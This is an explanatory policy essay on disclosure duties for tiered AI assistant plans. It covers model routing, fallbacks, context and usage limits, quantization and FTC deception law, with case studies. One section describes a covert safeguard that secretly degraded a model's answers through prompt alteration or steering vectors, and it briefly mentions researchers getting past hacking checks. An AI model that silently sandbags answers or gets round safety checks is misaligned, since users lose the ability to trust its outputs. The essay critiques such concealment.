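# What Regulators Should Require AI Companies to Disclose About the Accuracy and Capability of Tiered Models

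## What AI companies sell as tiers and what buyers are told

Companies that sell AI assistants usually offer each one in several tiers, which are versions of the product sold or given away on different terms. OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a free plan, a range of monthly subscriptions and seats that employers buy for their staff. Anthropic does much the same with Claude, and Google with Gemini. The assistants run on large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce new text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A company normally runs several models side by side because the larger ones do better on hard tasks but cost more to run. Models that share a family name, such as GPT-6 Luna, Sol and Astra, are variants of one another.

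A subscription therefore bundles a model, an amount of computing per answer, a usage allowance and a set of permissions. The seller knows what is in the bundle and can change it overnight, but the buyer sees only text, and fluent text looks much the same whichever variant produced it. Whether the law should require sellers to describe the bundle, and in how much detail, depends first on what can vary inside it.

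### How one tier differs from another

The most visible difference between tiers is the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page updated in late November 2026, assigns GPT-5.6 Luna to people on the Free plan and on Go, the lowest paid plan, and GPT-6 Sol to most of those who pay more. Luna is the fastest and cheapest model in its family. When OpenAI made it the default for free users in August 2026 and lifted the cap on their text chats, The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* described the change as more chats but a weaker model. Luna is weaker than Sol, but it made fewer factual errors in OpenAI's own test than GPT-5.5 Instant, the older model it replaced, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026). Because the lowest tier can still be better than the product it replaced, buyers can learn little about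 a tier's quality from its rank.

One name can also cover two versions of a model. In the same month, OpenAI tuned GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday conversation and put the tuned version only in ChatGPT's chat window. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, Work and Codex, the company's tools for longer office tasks and for programming, kept the existing version.

Two tiers can run the same model but differ in reasoning effort, the amount of computation a model does before it answers. Reasoning models generate intermediate steps first, and more steps tend to help on hard problems. ChatGPT offers the settings Instant, Medium, High and Extra High. Plus subscribers can go up to High, and Extra High requires Pro or a company plan. According to OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many developers' models, GPT-6 Astra Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-6 Astra, but a typical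 request costs several times more because the Pro mode uses far more reasoning tokens. Companies can also change what a setting provides. On January 10, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking at the Standard and Light settings, and by mistake at Extended, without changing the model's name.

The context window is the amount of text that a model can take in at once. In April 2026 Google gave free users of Gemini 32,000 tokens, Plus subscribers 128,000 and subscribers to its higher plans a million, which Google said holds 1,500 pages. At that rate the free window holds about 48 pages. Google warned that when a document overflows the window, the answer may leave out some of the content or miss connections within it. The difference is easy to overlook because the user still gets an answer. OpenAI's *Pricing* in June 2026 listed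 ChatGPT's free window as 27,000 tokens, with room for about 12 pages of the user's own text, since instructions, stored memories and the reply also take up space.

Usage limits cap how much a buyer can request in a given period. Google used to limit the number of prompts, allowing 30 a day to its 3.1 Pro model on the Plus plan, 100 on the Pro plan and 500 on the Ultra plan. In May 2026 it began measuring computing use instead, so a long chat or a generated video uses up the allowance faster than a short question.

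Quantization is harder to see from outside. A model consists of billions of numbers, and a host can store each one at lower precision, such as 4 or 8 bits instead of 16. The compressed copy needs less memory and costs less to run, sometimes with a loss of quality, and it can have the same name as the original. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not mention quantization on their plan pages. The practice matters most on services such as OpenRouter, where different companies host the same model and compete on price.

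Safeguards can remove abilities from one variant and leave them in another. Anthropic's Fable models run automatic checks on every request, and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists the subjects that trigger them: offensive hacking techniques, a large share of biology questions with both peaceful and harmful uses, and a few tasks in building advanced language models. These requests normally go to a less capable Opus model. The checks also cover files, search results and stored memories, so a user can trigger one without typing anything about these subjects. Anthropic warns people who do even routine security work to expect frequent switches. Access can also depend on who the buyer is. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a programme that gives vetted life-science organisations access to the company's most capable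 models.

That hand-over of a request to a less capable model is a fallback. Safety checks cause some fallbacks and exhausted allowances cause others. On the $200 ChatGPT plan, a subscriber who uses up the week's GPT-6 Pro allowance moves automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium. In March 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking, but left the mini model out of their model menu. A router instead chooses a variant for each request, as OpenAI's did when the company launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Routing can help the buyer. Free users sometimes got the stronger Thinking model for a hard question until OpenAI stopped the automatic switching for them that December, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI defaults free users to cheapest model to cut back on costs* reported.

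### Four kinds of buyer

Most people who use these assistants pay nothing for them. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants and weighted the answers to match the population of users. In the survey, 32 percent of ChatGPT users had a paid plan, compared with 34 percent of Claude users and 18 percent of Gemini users. Of ChatGPT's paying users, 79 percent paid out of their own pocket. These subscribers compare plans on a single web page and have no practical way to test them.

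Developers buy by the token and get more detail than consumers do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, a knowledge cutoff date and five settings for reasoning effort. At those prices, a request with 1,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens costs 11 cents. Developers usually name the exact model they want, but OpenAI's *Chat Latest* describes a name whose underlying model OpenAI will update regularly, and recommends a fixed model for serious use. When a request is blocked, Anthropic automatically switches consumers to a fallback model unless they have turned this off in the settings. For developers, it leaves switching off and returns a code for the reason.

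When a company buys ChatGPT seats, its administrators decide which models employees can use. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* describes a Standard seat with 15 messages a month to the Pro models and a Premium seat with 50 a week. For Work and Codex, OpenAI estimates that a Standard seat allows 5 to 45 messages to GPT-6 Astra every five hours. The range is wide because a long task uses far more computing than a short one. OpenAI may also add reasoning while an employee has Instant selected, and this can count against the employee's reasoning allowance. OpenAI tells Enterprise customers that the model behind Instant can change as newer ones arrive.

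Software can also choose what to buy. OpenRouter sends each request to one of the hosts of the chosen model, and its Balanced mode picks the host by price and speed. An AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps for a person, can choose models in a similar way. Such software needs information in fixed fields it can read. If price and speed have fields and accuracy has none, the software will probably choose without considering accuracy.

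### Five things a seller can disclose

A seller could tell any of these buyers about five different things. The sample notices below are invented, and so are their figures.

- *Identity* is which model, at which settings, produced an answer: "Opus 5 wrote this reply after a safety check stopped Fable 5.2."
- *Capability* is what kinds of task a tier can do, and how well: "On this plan the assistant completed 60 of 100 programming tasks."
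- *Accuracy* is how often the answers are wrong: "Eight in every hundred answers to medical questions contained a factual error."
- *Limits* are the points at which the service stops or gets worse: "This plan reads up to 12 pages at once and moves to a smaller model after 50 messages a day."
- *Change over time* is what the seller has altered behind an unchanged name: "On January 10 we cut the time this model spends on a question."

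Capability and accuracy overlap, but a buyer can need one without the other. A model that solves harder problems than its predecessor may still invent a court case when it has no answer.

Sellers mostly report capability through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare models. Each score applies to one model at one effort level, so a figure for Astra at its highest setting is a poor guide to what a free user gets, even setting aside the benchmark's own weaknesses. The usual measure of accuracy is the hallucination rate, or how often a model presents a false statement as fact. The rate depends on what the tester counts. If one of an answer's twenty claims is false, a tester who scores whole answers marks it wrong, while one who scores claims marks it 95 percent right. Developers publish much of this testing in system cards, which report a model's tests, limits and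 safeguards. Because the cards describe models rather than plans, subscribers have to work out which card applies to their plan.

### What the plan pages contain

The table compares ChatGPT's help page with Anthropic's plan page from late November 2026 and Google's *Get more out of Gemini* from early December. It covers only personal plans.

| | OpenAI: ChatGPT | Anthropic: Claude | Google: Gemini app |
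|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Free and Go: GPT-5.6 Luna. Higher plans: GPT-6 Sol, or GPT-6.2 where it has arrived; Pro adds GPT-6 Pro | Free: Sonnet and Haiku. Pro adds Opus, and Fable for extra credits. Max and Ultra include Fable | Free: "Auto model selection". Plus: Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Pro adds Neon; Ultra adds Carbon |
| Capability | A phrase for each thinking level, such as "Extended thinking" | A yes or no for each feature | Feature lists, and phrases such as "frontier performance in complex workflows" |
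| Accuracy | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, apart from a Google Home footnote telling users to check responses |
| Limits | Free text chats unlimited, within abuse safeguards; no figures for Thinking | Multiples of an unstated amount; context window "up to 1M", varying by model | Plus 2x and Pro 4x the free allowance; Ultra 5x or 20x Pro |
| Change over time | "Latest" moves to the new model; a specific choice of GPT-5.6 Sol stays | Price and plans may change at Anthropic's discretion | Nothing about the models |

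The three companies tell buyers a good deal about which models a plan includes but much less about which one will answer. Google names no model in its free plan, and elsewhere on the same page it still calls 3.1 Pro its leading model while selling Gemini 4. OpenAI says only that ChatGPT "may continue with another available model" after a user reaches a Thinking limit. Anthropic discloses more when Claude switches models, showing users a notice and labeling the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. But that information is in the conversation and in help articles, so someone comparing plans would not find it in the plan table.

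Usage limits have become vaguer. Until May 2026, Google listed how many prompts a day each plan allowed. It now lists multiples of "standard limits", which it does not define. OpenAI reasonably argues about Work and Codex that a fixed number of messages is a poor guide to remaining usage when one task can use many times the computing of another. But buyers can't work out their remaining usage from a multiple of an undefined limit either, and a company can lower that limit without changing the plan's description.

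Changes are hardest to follow because the companies record them separately from the plan descriptions. OpenAI's log first mentioned the January cuts to thinking time on February 4, twenty-five days after the first cut. In September, OpenAI announced in *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* a lower usage allowance on the $200 plan at the same price, but did not say how large the reduction was. It cancelled the cut on October 29, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. According to the same notes, Free and Go users were to move to GPT-6 Luna from October 8, but the late-November help page still lists GPT-5.6 Luna for them. The help page may be out of date or the rollout may have stalled, and a free user cannot tell which from the two documents.

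None of the three plan pages mentions accuracy. In August, OpenAI's announcement of the new default included a comparison of models on questions about money, medicine and law. Help Net Security reported that the share of answers containing a factual mistake was about 62 percent lower for Luna than for GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68 percent lower for Sol. Without the older model's error rate, a buyer cannot work out the rate for either model. If GPT-5.5 Instant made mistakes in 10 answers out of 100, Luna would do so in 3.8 and Sol in 3.2; if it made mistakes in 30, the figures would be 11.4 and 9.6. In both cases, faulty answers are about a fifth more common from Luna than from Sol. Someone deciding whether to pay for ChatGPT would want that number, but has to derive it from an internal test of a model that OpenAI has since replaced as the default for paying users.

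## Cases in which buyers did not get the model they expected

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one new model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners that defend important software, and Claude Fable 5 went on general sale. A set of safeguards on Fable separates the two tiers. In its launch post, Anthropic described three of them: automatic checks on hacking, on biology and chemistry, and on distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). Each led to a visible switch to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic added that more than 95 percent of sessions involved no switch, and that in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos.

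### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic described a fourth safeguard only in the 319-page system card. The company has since rewritten the passage, but the programmer and blogger Simon Willison quoted the original in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). Anthropic planned to limit Fable's help with building the most advanced language models, including help with designing chips or systems that train a model across many machines. It would do this without handing the requests to another model or showing the user any sign of it. Instead, Anthropic would alter the user's prompt, use a steering vector to push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or add a small piece of extra training.

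Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. If those organisations sent only their proportional share of requests, the safeguard would have weakened roughly three in ten of their answers. They probably send more than their share, which would lower that figure, but the safeguard still made the product substantially worse for them.

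The hidden safeguard also undercut the launch post's claim that Fable matched Mythos in 95 percent of sessions. A weakened answer involved no fallback, so a session that contained one could still count toward the 95 percent. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), Anthropic's guide for developers, came out the same day and gave them no better warning. It listed three categories of blocked request.

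Researchers found the paragraph within hours and protested. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that on June 10 Anthropic told Fortune it would make the safeguard visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". Requests that the check flagged would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, like other flagged requests. The June 11 changelog entry in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records that the safeguard now triggers a fallback. It does not mention that users could not see the earlier version, so someone who reads only the current card could miss what the dispute was about.

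The same card shows a more ordinary gap between what Anthropic measured and what it sold. Anthropic ran some tests on Fable with its safeguards on, so the results include answers from Opus 4.8. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 programming tasks, Mythos scored 88.0 percent, Fable 84.3 and Opus 4.8 82.7. Fable had fallen back to Opus in 20.9 percent of attempts. If those attempts had earned the Opus average and the rest the Mythos average, Fable would have scored about 86.9, so the switch lowered the score more than its frequency suggests. Perhaps the checks fire on tasks where Mythos has the largest lead, or perhaps changing models midway through a task itself hurts performance. On SWE-bench Pro, another programming test, the safeguards made almost no difference, with Mythos scoring 80.3 and Fable 80.

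Those are useful disclosures, and few sellers publish anything like them. But in many rows of the summary table, including both health tests, Anthropic reports a score for Mythos and none for Fable, the version most people can buy. On HealthBench Professional, Mythos scored 66.0 and Opus 4.8 scored 56.9. At launch, Fable sent almost every biology question to Opus, and the checks also caught everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. The Opus score was therefore probably the better guide for a Fable subscriber with a medical question. That stopped being true in August, when Anthropic narrowed the checks and cut biology fallbacks to Opus by about 85 percent in its own testing (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

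### Should a safety fallback be visible?

Anthropic hid the fourth safeguard because users who see a notice after every blocked request can reword the request until no notice appears. According to the company's statement, reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), a visible safeguard has to be robust against such probing, and making it robust takes time. An invisible safeguard can be narrower, so Anthropic could release the model sooner and wrongly flag very few people.

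Fable's visible safeguards turned out to be both breakable and imprecise. Amazon researchers found a way past its hacking checks within days of the launch, and on June 12 the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone. The model returned on July 1 with a new check that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the new check also caused more false alarms in routine programming.

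Still, the argument is not enough to justify Anthropic's secrecy. The company considered hacking and biological weapons dangerous enough to require its strongest safeguards, and it made those safeguards visible from the first day. It's hard to see why help with training language models called for more secrecy than help with biological weapons. Anthropic also found another way to discourage probing. In June, developers paid nothing for a request that a check blocked before the model had answered. By September, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the company charged for such blocks when they concerned biology, distillation or frontier model development, to disrupt coordinated attacks. People flagged by mistake now pay for these refusals, but they know they were refused.

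Critics mostly talked about trust. Nathan Lambert, who develops openly available models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model which becomes less intelligent without telling him is "categorically misaligned", and that he could not rely on it in his own field. This objection is less about the number of weakened answers than about the doubt they create. Someone who works near the forbidden topic and gets a poor answer can't tell whether the question was hard, the model made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic intervened. With a notice they would know, but without one they have reason to doubt thousands of answers that nobody touched. Lambert credited Anthropic for the quick change but thought it did not fully restore trust.

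Hidden interference can also have harmful effects that its designers do not intend. Anthropic disclosed in the system card that early prototypes of the fourth safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in the model. It did not report such failures in the version it launched. If the launched version had caused them, users would have mistaken them for limits of the model's ability.

Some of the protest was about whether Anthropic should restrict this work at all. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, told his followers that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own research while sabotaging everyone else's. A LessWrong writer argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the restriction was legitimate and only the concealment was a serious mistake. The newsletter of DeepLearning.AI, a machine learning education company, objected in *Behold Mythos!* that weakening help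 for possible competitors was worrying even if users were notified. Disclosure rules can't resolve that disagreement, but they can make sure that affected buyers know about the restriction and can go elsewhere.

The best argument for disclosing a model switch is that a seller can do so without revealing what triggered it. Anthropic's API returns a broad category such as "bio" but doesn't identify the words that caused the problem. An attacker still learns whether an attempt failed, but could learn much of that anyway by checking whether a weakened model's answers work. Honest users have less reason to check, so they lose more when a switch is hidden.

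A notice also has to reach the person who needs it. Cursor, a programming tool, lets its customers choose Fable but passes the requests to Anthropic. In the forum thread *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*, a customer who suspected that Opus was answering asked how to tell. The reply from Cursor's side was that the editor had no indicator and still showed the request as Fable 5, and that Opus would appear only in the usage or billing breakdown. Anthropic had supplied the information, but software had to look for it. Bricken and colleagues explain that if a check blocks a request before any text appears, the stream that follows carries no marker of the switch. Later answers in the same conversation may go straight to Opus, also without a marker. Developers have to read the final usage record to be sure which model answered.

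The Fable safeguard is publicly known because Anthropic disclosed it. A company that hid the same interference would have faced no protest, and outsiders would have struggled to prove it. One case can't show how common such interference is, and other sellers may have learned from this one to write shorter system cards. A duty to disclose would keep candid companies from being at a disadvantage only if someone could also detect companies that didn't disclose.

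### ChatGPT's router and the GPT-4o switch

OpenAI's dispute began when it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and replaced ChatGPT's long menu of models with a router that picked between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. The router was supposed to spare people from choosing. OpenAI also removed GPT-4o, an older model that many subscribers were attached to.

By one measure the router worked. A few days after the launch, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reported that the daily share of free users who used a reasoning model had risen from under 1 percent to 7 percent, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7 to 24 percent. Most people had evidently never picked the stronger model for themselves. These are OpenAI's own figures from a week when many people were trying a new product, and they count people who received reasoning but don't measure whether their answers improved. Still,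 they make it hard to argue that hidden routing always cheats the buyer, since at least some free users got better service than they would have chosen.

Many users still felt cheated, complaining that GPT-5 was worse than the models it replaced and that they could not tell which model they were using. Altman said the router had broken down for part of the first day, making GPT-5 seem much less capable than it was. He promised to make it clearer which model was answering, and OpenAI soon gave paying users GPT-4o back and restored the option to choose between fast and slower answers. The breakdown shows why labels matter even when routing is meant to help users. Those sent to the fast model by mistake saw the name GPT-5 and judged GPT-5 by the fast model's answers.

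The problem recurred in September, when subscribers who had selected GPT-4o noticed that another model was answering some of their messages, particularly emotional ones. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, said OpenAI was testing a system that moved individual sensitive messages to a model better suited to them, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked. OpenAI had announced a plan of this kind at the beginning of the month. It had therefore disclosed the general policy, as Anthropic later did with Fable, but it did not notify users when the policy applied to them.

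The probing argument is weak here, because a person in distress is not usually trying to get around a filter. A better argument for discretion is that a notice could feel like a diagnosis, because a person in distress may not want to read that software has classified them as fragile. A small label with the model's name would avoid this, since it need not give the reason. Telling users only when they ask is a poor substitute, because people ask only once they suspect something.

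Free users benefited from the router for about four months, until OpenAI ended automatic switching. They could still choose the reasoning model manually, but Altman's figures suggest that few would. A typical free user therefore had less access to the product's best answers, though its name had not changed.

### Usage allowances in court

Buyers can also get the model they expected but much less use of it than they expected. Anthropic sells two Max plans, named 5x and 20x for their advertised usage relative to the cheaper Pro plan. On June 14, 2026, Karl Kahn, a subscriber in Washington, DC, filed a proposed class action in federal court in San Francisco, *Kahn v Anthropic PBC* (2026), alleging that the company did not deliver those multiples.

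Kahn's evidence comes largely from Anthropic. Around July 28, 2025, the company emailed subscribers that it would introduce weekly limits, and estimated how many hours of Claude Code, its programming tool, most people could expect each week. Each subscriber received only the email for their own plan. Kahn's lawyers put the three emails side by side. The last column of the table was calculated from the same figures by dividing the monthly price by the weekly hours.

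| Plan | Monthly price | Sonnet 4 hours a week | Multiple of Pro | Price per weekly hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | 40 to 80 | 1 | 25 to 50 cents |
| Max 5x | $100 | 140 to 280 | 3.5 | 36 to 71 cents |
| Max 20x | $200 | 240 to 480 | 6 | 42 to 83 cents |

By these numbers, an hour of Sonnet 4 cost more on the 20x plan than on either cheaper plan, although Anthropic's sign-up page advertised 20x as a 50 percent saving. In the emails, Anthropic promised 15 to 35 hours a week of Opus 4, the stronger model, on 5x and 24 to 40 on 20x, so a subscriber who paid twice as much got 14 to 60 percent more hours.

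Anthropic answers that the multiples never referred to weekly usage. According to Mealey's *Anthropic* (2026), a legal news report of September 1, the company asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that its terms clearly promised extra usage per session and would not mislead a reasonable consumer. Sessions reset every five hours. When Anthropic launched Max in April 2025, there was no weekly limit, so a multiple per session was close to a multiple overall. Anthropic added a weekly limit that August and kept the plan names. Both sides could therefore be right about the arithmetic, because a 20x plan can allow twenty times as much usage per session and six times as much per week.

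A group of subscribers filed another class action on September 8. Engadget's *Anthropic users are taking the company to court over Max subscription terms* (2026) treats it as a new suit that follows Kahn's. It concerns the same gap between session and weekly limits. Anthropic explains the limits on a support page, but the plaintiffs' lawyer Monica Vaca argues that people have to click through several links to understand them. Neither report records a ruling on whether the advertising was misleading, so the claims remain allegations. How much the support page helps Anthropic will depend on American law on misleading omissions.

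The hours in the emails are also estimates for "most" users of a model that Anthropic has since replaced. They vary with project size and the way people work, and they don't show what any subscriber received in 2026. But the emails show that in July 2025 Anthropic could express a plan's allowance in hours. It gave existing customers the hours and buyers the multiple.

In a 2026 class action, subscribers to the AI search service Perplexity allege that the company cut what their plans included partway through a term they had already paid for. If this is true, even a perfect description of the plans at purchase would not have protected them. Unlike monthly subscribers, who can leave after a cut, people who have paid for a year can only ask for a refund.

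### Declines that nobody planned

Some buyers get a worse product because the seller made a mistake. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three bugs had lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September. One sent some requests to servers set up for a different context window. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the third interfered with how the system picks the next token. Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, but acknowledged that its tests had missed the decline users were describing.

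That admission makes a disclosure rule harder to design. Users had complained for weeks, and many suspected that the company was quietly saving money. The answers had got worse, but Anthropic says that saving money was not the reason. No notice could have told users this at the time, because the company did not know. A rule could only require the company to keep testing the live service and to report a decline promptly once it finds one.

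In January 2026, OpenAI accidentally cut the thinking time of one setting while deliberately shortening others. Goldman reported that in early 2026 Anthropic had quietly made changes to Claude Code that developers said made it perform worse. To a buyer, a bug, a cost cut and a well-meant adjustment all look like an assistant that has become less useful under the same name.

### Which disclosure was missing

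The table sorts the cases by the kind of information the buyer lacked and shows where it could be found, if anywhere.

| Case | What was missing | Where the buyer could have found it |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, hidden safeguard | Identity and capability | A paragraph in the system card, but nothing in the conversation |
| Fable 5 in Cursor | Identity | The usage or billing breakdown |
| GPT-5 router at launch | Identity | No clear label until after the complaints |
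| GPT-4o switching | Identity | A general announcement, or ChatGPT's reply to a direct question |
| End of routing for free users | Change over time | Outside the chat |
| Claude Max (alleged) | Limits | Support pages and emails to existing subscribers |
| Perplexity (alleged) | Change over time | Not at the time of purchase |
| Claude bugs of 2025 | Accuracy and change over time | Anthropic's account, after the event |

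The information most often missing in these cases is which model handled a request. It is also the easiest to disclose, because the seller's own systems record it. Usage limits are nearly as easy to disclose when the seller has already estimated them in hours. Accuracy comes up only in the case of the bugs, but the lack of published accuracy figures made several of the other disputes harder to settle. When people complained that GPT-5 or Claude had got worse, neither they nor the company could point to a published error rate for the service as it ran the week before.

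## United States law on misleading omissions

Congress has passed no law on what an AI company must tell buyers about its model tiers. The closest federal law is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which has banned "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce since 1938. It does not list facts that sellers must publish, but it applies when a seller misleads people, including by leaving something out.

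### The deception test

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces section 5, still uses the test for deception that it set out in a letter to Congress in October 1983. The FTC must show that a representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances, and that it is material, meaning likely to affect which products people buy or how they use them (FTC, 1983).

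A claim that misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers is deceptive. When a seller aims a product at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the claim. The FTC could therefore interpret the same sentence differently in a guide for programmers and on a sign-up page.

The FTC presumes that a claim is material if it is express, if the seller meant to imply it, or if it concerns health, safety, cost or a central characteristic such as performance. For other implied claims, the FTC promised in 1983 to take "special caution" in judging whether they are material. It need not prove that anyone was injured, as the advertisers' association ANA (2025) notes, or that the seller meant to deceive.

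### Half-truths and plain silence

Sellers leave out most facts about their products, so the FTC soon had to decide which omissions are unlawful. It addressed the question in *International Harvester* (1984), a case about petrol tractors. If a driver loosened the fuel cap on a hot tractor, petrol could spray out and catch fire, and such fires had badly burned about a dozen people. The company had known of the hazard for years without adequately warning owners.

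The Commission distinguished half-truths from pure omissions. A half-truth leaves out a fact that buyers need to correctly understand what the seller has told them or what the sale itself implies, such as that the product is fit for ordinary use. A pure omission is silence on a subject about which the seller has created no impression, so any false belief buyers have about it did not come from the seller. The Commission held that only half-truths are deceptive, because buyers can have more false beliefs than any seller could correct. It classed the tractor maker's silence as a pure omission but still condemned it as unfair.

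Unfairness has a separate test, which Congress later wrote into the Act. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Burns easily meet the injury requirement. A somewhat worse answer from a chatbot may not, although a small harm to a large number of people can count as substantial.

The lack of error rates on the plan pages looks like a pure omission, because the companies claim almost nothing about accuracy there. But if a hosting company sells access to a well-known open model and runs a heavily quantized copy that answers worse, its silence about the compression is arguably a half-truth. The name implies the model that its developer released and tested. The same is true when a company promises a named model in a plan and sends some requests to a smaller one without saying so.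 Section 5 is therefore a better tool for addressing omissions about a model's identity and a plan's limits than about accuracy, because sellers constantly make claims about the first two.

### A 98 percent detector and "unlimited" data

Under the FTC's substantiation doctrine, anyone who makes an objective claim implies that they had a reasonable basis for it at the time, so a seller that publishes a figure needs evidence for it. The FTC exempts puffery, meaning vague praise that ordinary people do not take literally. The doctrine protects buyers from invented numbers, but it also makes vague praise legally safer for sellers than publishing figures.

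The FTC's case against Workado shows how the doctrine applies to an accuracy claim. The company promoted its AI Content Detector, a tool that judges whether a person or a machine wrote a text, as "98 percent" accurate. The FTC's April 2025 complaint cited independent testing that put the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content at 53 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

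The FTC's explanation was that Workado's tool suited a different kind of text from the one its customers were checking. According to Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025), the agency alleged that the underlying model was trained only on academic abstracts and ChatGPT output, while Workado advertised training on blog posts and Wikipedia entries. CyberScoop, citing the complaint, reported that Workado had not built or trained the model, which came from Hugging Face, a public library of models. The final order, which the FTC approved in August 2025, bars the company from advertising the accuracy of its detectors unless it has competent and reliable evidence.

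An AI company would make the same mistake by printing its strongest model's benchmark score, even a genuine one, beside the price of a cheaper plan.

A seller must also put its caveats where buyers will see them. AT&T Mobility sold phone plans with "unlimited" data, and in 2011 it began slowing data for customers who passed a threshold, in some cases as little as two gigabytes a month. The FTC sued in 2014, alleging that AT&T had slowed data for at least 3.5 million customers more than 25 million times. AT&T responded that it had announced the practice in bill notices and a press release, and that it affected only about 3 percent of customers. In 2019, after a long dispute over whether the FTC had authority over a phone company, AT&T agreed to pay $60 million, mostly for refunds. It also agreed to disclose such limits prominently whenever it advertises the speed or amount of data, and not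 to hide them in fine print or behind links.

Both companies settled, so the cases reflect the FTC's view of the law more than a court's. But the FTC's view on fine print is old and widely shared. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026) traces it through decades of cases to the rule that fine print does not cure a contrary impression made by more prominent text. The subscribers suing Anthropic over its Max plans cannot invoke section 5, which only the FTC can enforce, but a court that reasoned the same way under state law would give little weight to a support page several clicks from the offer. Anthropic's better defence is that "20x", unlike "unlimited", has no plain meaning without a stated baseline.

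### The proposed statement on "suppression of accuracy"

In 2026 the FTC proposed to apply the test to how companies train AI as well as to what they claim about it. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump had directed the agency to explain how section 5 applies to state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of their models. On July 1 the FTC (2026) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a draft policy statement.

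The FTC's reasoning starts with marketing claims, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). The agency quotes Anthropic describing Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI describing Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". It infers from such phrases that the whole industry promises AI systems that aim to give the best output possible within the limits of technology and resources, so users reasonably expect accurate answers. On this theory, a company that secretly trains its model to put another objective first deceives users, whatever its motive. The FTC's main example is a developer that trains a model to correct "historical injustices" in the facts. The theory does not cover hallucinations because developers do not create them on purpose.

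A company can avoid liability by disclosing what it has done. The FTC would not accept a disclaimer in the terms of service and doubts that a single notice that later disappears would be enough. The further a system departs from what users expect, the more prominent and lasting the disclosure has to be. The law firm Steptoe found little guidance in the draft on what wording would suffice.

None of this is likely to apply to ordinary disputes about tiers. A company that routes free users to a cheap model to save money could say it is giving the best output its resources allow, which is all the supposed promise covers. A disappointed subscriber would do better under the older half-truth doctrine.

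The FTC also argues that federal law overrides, or preempts, a state law that would force a company to deceive its customers. It is targeting Colorado's revised AI law, which takes effect in January 2027, because it believes that liability for discriminatory results will push developers to distort accurate answers. Sayyed, who ran the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, pointed out that if disclosure prevents deception, as the FTC holds, a company can adjust its model for Colorado, tell its users, and obey both laws. By the same logic, a state law requiring a notice whenever a company switches models would not conflict with section 5, since the notice makes deception less likely.

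The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was still a proposal in the Federal Register at the end of August, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December.

Opposition came from groups that seldom agree. Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), objected in a joint comment that the FTC would be deciding which answers count as accurate. They compared this to an agency ordering newspapers that promise to report the truth to change their editing or carry a disclaimer. A later Commission could use the same power over vaccines or climate science. They also argued that accuracy has a clear meaning for a single fact, or for a program that reads medical scans, but not for a language model's behaviour as a whole.

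TechFreedom, a free-market think tank, disputed the supposed promise. In *Comments of TechFreedom*, Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) pointed out that encyclopedias advertised impartiality and accuracy for a century without trouble from the FTC, and that the agency's chairman declined in 2004 to investigate the Fox News slogan "Fair and Balanced". They also traced the draft's main statistic, that users accept AI output without checking it more than 90 percent of the time, to a magazine column about an Anthropic report. In that report, 8.7 percent of users checked facts during their conversations with Claude. The figure would presumably miss users who checked an answer in a search engine. Szóka and colleagues also noted that people who don't check may simply be busy.

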